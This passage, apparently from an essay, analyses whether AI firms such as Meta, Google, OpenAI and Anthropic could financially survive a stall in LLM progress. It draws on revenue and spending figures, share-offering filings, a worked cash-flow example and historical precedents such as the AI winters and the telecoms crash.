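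A general stall would also make some alternatives worse. Meta gets high offers for its computing power because AI firms are short of it. If they stopped training larger models, they would need less, and Thompson's rental plan would bring in less money just when Meta needed it most. People using existing models would offset some of the lost demand, especially if those models became cheaper.

Using the chips for advertising is more reliable. Meta expects to spend about $140 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, which would cost roughly $25 billion a year if all of it lasted five and a half years. Advertising was bringing in about $238 billion a year by mid-2026, so it would have to earn nearly 11% more than it otherwise would to cover one year's building. Meta reported that better models had raised conversions on Facebook (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 15.7%.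 Zuckerberg's fallback is therefore believable for a year or two of spending at this rate. It wouldn't justify spending $140 billion every year, because advertising revenue would have to rise by another 11% to cover each year's purchases.

New products can also compete with the business that pays for them. Meta wants its Muse agents to shop on people's behalf, and Wallace (2026) warns in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms* that this could disrupt Meta's advertising. An Instagram ad may prompt a person to buy a coat on impulse, but it wouldn't have that effect on an agent told to find the cheapest waterproof coat.

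### Profit pulls towards the ordinary

Google is the strongest example of a firm that could turn to other products, because it already has driverless taxis, protein models and weather forecasts, and enough income to support them for decades. But it would have strong reasons to put idle chips and researchers to work on advertising instead. Judging by Meta's advertising, a 1% improvement is worth about $2.4 billion a year and can come from a single new model. That sum is more than Alphabet's other ventures brought in during all of 2024.

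For Meta, only the weaker claim holds: the firm would survive and profitably reuse much of what it had built. The same is probably true of Microsoft and Amazon, which have large cloud businesses and many other products. Nvidia would survive too, but no robot business could soon replace its sales to AI developers. OpenAI could show adverts to its enormous audience, as long as people kept using its products. The argument fits Anthropic worst, since nearly everything it sells is access to Claude.

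Any of these firms might also delay deciding whether to turn to other products. Astral Codex Ten expects them to respond to a stall by trying successors to LLMs, and Meta's behaviour after Llama 4 supports that guess. The researchers best able to start a new line of business would then be busy looking for a new method. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the most reason to commit to that search, because they have the least other business to rely on.

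## Whether the money would outlast a stall

Searching for a new method costs money, and so do robots, drug trials and half-used data centres. Google and Meta could fund all of this for years from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts for far more computing power than they can pay for from today's revenue, so their plans depend on growth or investors.

### A bubble in something that works

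*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* defines a bubble as investment so large that AI companies can't earn enough to justify it. By this definition, a bubble can burst even if the technology works well. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but passenger numbers kept rising.

AI shares could also hold their value while progress slowed, if customers went on finding uses for existing models. Anthropic's valuation shows how much growth investors expect. The stock market values the company at about $1.4 trillion, which is 140 times its adjusted operating profit of about $10 billion a year. That profit leaves out stock-based pay and some one-off charges. To justify the same valuation at a more ordinary multiple of 25, profit would have to reach $56 billion. That would take $373 billion of revenue a year at the present margin of 15%, over five times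 the current rate, or $140 billion at a margin of 40%, about twice the current rate. A stall might therefore be bearable even for Anthropic's shareholders if it let the company raise its margin by spending less on training, but not if it started a price war.

The bubble essay appeared when OpenAI expected about $20 billion in annual revenue, and it treats the firms' lack of profit as a sign of trouble. A commenter replied that the leading model company should be earning at least $50 billion a year by 2030, and called this a very conservative estimate. Anthropic passed that rate in the summer of 2026. The firms have found customers, but they have also promised to spend far more than anyone was discussing when the essay was written.

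### What the firms earn and owe

The periods in this table differ, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft have increased their spending since.

| Firm | Period | Revenue | Spending on computing | Debt and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Not published | About $750 billion of computing power through 2030 |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $9.9 billion | $895 billion, half of it due by the end of 2030 |
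| Meta | July to September 2026 | $64.6 billion | $34.9 billion | Sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $403 billion | $91 billion | Sold a 100-year bond in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $282 billion | $88 billion | OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion order backlog in December 2025 |

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But the company lost about $13.5 billion, so it spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. It also expects to burn about 80% more cash this year than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash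 burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In July, it had told investors to expect a total outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

That plan needs outside money even if everything goes well. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Subtracting all of 2026's expected cash burn from the July figure still leaves over $230 billion to fund. Radar Digital also relays that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed from about $50 billion between September and the end of November.

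Investors are still funding AI firms, but they have become more selective. In December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a funding round after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, sold $81.3 billion of shares in November, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its share price rose 17% on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). An investor in both firms said their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

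Even the rich firms have less cash to spare than they used to. Alphabet generated about $165 billion in cash from its operations in 2025, and in February 2026 it told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year. It can easily borrow the difference, and it could stop building. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, so it pays much more to borrow.

### What the filings warn about

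In the amended version of its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that some of the companies building data centres for it rely on outside lenders. If credit tightens, the computing power could arrive late, shrink or cost more. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports this warning and also that $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry termination rights or preconditions, such as the partner finding finance. The other $682 billion has neither. Such conditions are a danger while Anthropic is short of chips, but after a stall they might let it escape some contracts it no longer wanted.

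Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the business plan centres on a different bet, that Anthropic's models will take over the work of improving themselves. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if they don't. In its amended filing, Anthropic adds that AI may soon produce two years' worth of progress in one. It is therefore asking investors to prepare for faster progress, and a firm that expects this will sign larger contracts than one that fears a stall.

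In *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), a SiliconANGLE column, Jason Bloomberg argues that Anthropic left out the serious risk that its costs per unit of output will rise as it grows. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer from an LLM takes computing power. The latest quarter gives him some support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because the firm bought expensive computing power on short contracts. But the longer trend goes against Bloomberg's argument, since computing costs fell from roughly 145% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 58% a year later. That ratio includes training, so it doesn't cleanly measure the cost of an answer, but Anthropic would have struggled to cut it that much if its unit costs were rising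 sharply.

Companies that rent out chips are more exposed. When CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it told investors that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. It also warned that the pace of AI development and demand were uncertain. Most of CoreWeave's customers agree to pay whether or not they use the chips, and CoreWeave borrows against those agreements. If a large customer failed, CoreWeave would bear the loss first, followed by its lenders.

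### A lab whose growth halves

Suppose a lab had $20 billion in revenue last year, has $40 billion in the bank, and expects revenue to double every year. It signs fixed contracts for computing power on that basis. Revenue then grows by 50% a year, which would be fast for most companies.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Actual revenue | 30 | 45 | 67.5 |
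| Computing contracts | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| Staff and other costs | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash at year end, as planned | 35 | 40 | 80 |
| Cash at year end, actual | 25 | −5 | −57.5 |

The lab would run out of money ten months into the second year. It would have to approach investors well before then, probably late in the first year, with revenue 25% below plan and growth at half the promised rate.

Cutting research would save the lab relatively little, because its main expense is chips, which it has to pay for even if it stops training. The lab could reach the end of the second year by cutting staff and other costs by a third. In the third year it would be short by $52.5 billion, and dismissing everybody would save only $20 billion. If half the chips were for research, it could try to rent out $50 billion worth. Renting them out at 60% of what it paid would bring in $30 billion and leave a gap of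 $22.5 billion. If other labs were also getting rid of chips, it would quite possibly get only 30%, leaving a gap of $37.5 billion.

OpenAI resembles this lab. If its revenue doubled in 2027 instead of tripling, it would take in $70 billion instead of $105 billion. Its cash burn could then rise from $40 billion to as much as $75 billion, minus whatever it saved by serving fewer customers. It would probably get through 2027 but start 2028 with less than a year's worth of cash.

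Anthropic is in a much better position. Mowshowitz points out that by October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Counting a credit line, it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, and it raised about $118 billion more in November, excluding the sellers' share. It would have spent about $254 billion of this $264 billion by the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it paid for computing as its contracts require, and its other costs stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $22 billion.

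By this rough estimate, Anthropic could survive four years without growth, but it would then have almost no money left and about $448 billion of commitments still to meet. The estimate treats the credit line as cash and assumes that the contracts cover all of Anthropic's computing. If lower prices cut revenue by a fifth and it stayed there, the money would run out around the middle of 2030.

### If cheap models catch up

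Anybody with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so these models limit what the leading firms can charge. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, three months of progress is three or four points. If the leaders stopped improving and the followers kept improving, the gap would close in about three months. Customers could then switch to whichever company offered the open model most cheaply.

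Price pressure has already begun. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Some of that reduction came with new versions of Anthropic's own models, so rivals didn't cause all of it. On the day Anthropic filed to sell shares, OpenAI released a new model at half price, according to a headline in Yicai.

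A much bigger price cut would hurt. If Anthropic lowered its prices by 30%, it would need 43% more usage to earn the same revenue, and serving that usage would take more chips.

The leaders might keep some of their advantage. Developers of open-weight models improve them partly by training on the leaders' answers, so the last part of the gap could take much longer to close than the first. Business customers also pay for security, support and software that fits their work. And any company that runs an open-weight model has to buy computing power, so a price war would stop somewhere near the cost of running the models. At that price, a firm with cheap long-term contracts for computing power could still make money, but not enough to pay for the next $100 billion of data centres.

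### Training less, earning more

A stall could make an AI firm more profitable by letting it stop training bigger models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training. If a firm could cut most of its research and training spending and keep selling the same model, its finances would look much more like those of an ordinary software company.

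No firm can safely be the first to stop training new models. If the stall turned out to be temporary, as OpenAI's stall in pretraining was, a firm that had dismissed its training staff would be selling last year's model against a better one. If the stall lasted and every firm stopped training, their products would become more alike and prices would fall. The savings would last only for a firm that had something else to keep customers, such as ChatGPT's huge audience.

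Shareholders may not be able to force an AI firm to cut research. At Anthropic, for example, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. Outside investors can refuse to put in more money, but they can't vote to close the research department. This might let the founders keep a useful line of research going through a bad year, or spend everything on a method that has stopped working.

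### Who would buy a failed lab

The commenter who forecast $50 billion of revenue by 2030 also thinks that companies such as Google might survive a crash and be able to choose among the other firms' researchers and nearly finished data centres. Progress would then continue at fewer firms. The commenter guesses that, after a crash, the largest models of 2031 might have a third of the training compute they would otherwise have had. That threefold difference equals about eight months of growth if compute is growing fivefold a year, but more than three years of growth if spending has stopped rising and only chip efficiency is improving, at 40% a year.

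Researchers are easy to hire away from a failing firm, and half-built sites with a power connection would be valuable to anyone who still wanted to expand, though a stall might leave no one who did. Google, for example, would have less reason to buy a second set of data centres if it had just concluded that bigger models weren't worth the money. In early December, The Information was already reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, only months after Meta was getting high offers for its chips.

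The likely buyers would also have losses of their own. OpenAI's failure would remove a large part of Microsoft's order backlog, while Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. All three companies would survive, but their shareholders might not want them to make acquisitions. Competition authorities might object too, since a few very large companies would end up owning most of the industry.

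### Two winters and a glut of fibre

AI has lost its funding twice before. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. His main objection was that methods that solved toy problems did not scale to real ones, because the number of possibilities exploded. The council stopped supporting AI at all but a few universities. American military funders were cutting back at about the same time. Large British funding returned only in 1983, with the £350 million Alvey programme.

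The second AI winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker DEC tens of millions of dollars a year by checking customers' orders. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Many ran on specialised computers called Lisp machines, and in 1987 that market collapsed because ordinary workstations had become nearly as good and cost much less. Open-weight models might likewise catch up with the more expensive models that AI firms sell.

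Demand kept growing throughout the telecoms crash. In the late 1990s, American companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. By 2001 they were using less than a twentieth of the fibre. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing had spent more than $10 billion on its network, and a Singaporean buyer got control of the company for $250 million.

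| | What people lost | What others reused | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Lighthill, 1973 | Grants, research groups | Edinburgh's work on logic programming, which Japan took up in the 1980s | About 10 years |
| After expert systems, 1987 | Lisp machine makers, military projects | Business rules software, ideas from Lisp | 25 years until deep learning took off, less for other machine learning |
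| Telecoms, 2001 | Shareholders' and lenders' money, about half a million jobs | Fibre, at a fraction of its cost | About 5 years until online video used it widely, 15 for the Nasdaq index |

The telecoms crash is the closest precedent, because today's AI firms also have paying customers and could still go bankrupt if demand grew more slowly than they planned. The two AI winters involved far less revenue, and funders could leave without upsetting many users. More than a billion people now use AI, and someone would keep the best models running.

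But chips lose their value faster than fibre. A cable in the ground lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. If chips get 40% more efficient every year, new ones will do more than five times as much work per unit of electricity after five years, so a buyer who left the old ones idle for that long would probably scrap them. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer. Anthropic also relies less on debt than the telecoms companies that failed because they couldn't repay lenders. It has raised most of its money by selling shares, but its computing contracts are a lot like debt because it can't postpone the payments.

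### Would rival methods starve as well?

Investors tend to leave a whole field at once. According to the bubble essay, a crash would drive away funders, journalists and talented young people, including those who never believed in LLMs. Start-ups such as AMI Labs, which has no plan to earn revenue, would struggle to raise a second billion dollars from investors who had just lost money on LLMs.

The second AI winter suggests that inexpensive research can survive a funding collapse. During it, researchers published two of the main tools of later deep learning: LeCun's convolutional networks for reading handwriting, in 1989, and the LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory, in 1997. Both groups worked with small budgets and ordinary computers. They lacked hardware powerful enough to show how good their ideas were, but a crash today would leave plenty of such hardware behind.

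Suppose an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of full speed. A training run as large as GPT-3's would then cost about $400,000, one as large as GPT-4's about $28 million, and one as large as GPT-6 Astra's about $1.4 billion. These figures leave out salaries and failed attempts, but they suggest that a start-up with a billion dollars could test a new method many times at GPT-4's scale, and more often if a crash lowered rental prices. It couldn't afford a single run at Astra's scale. A crash would do the most harm to a method that had passed its early tests but needed a very large run to confirm that it worked, unless Google or another surviving firm was willing to pay for the run.
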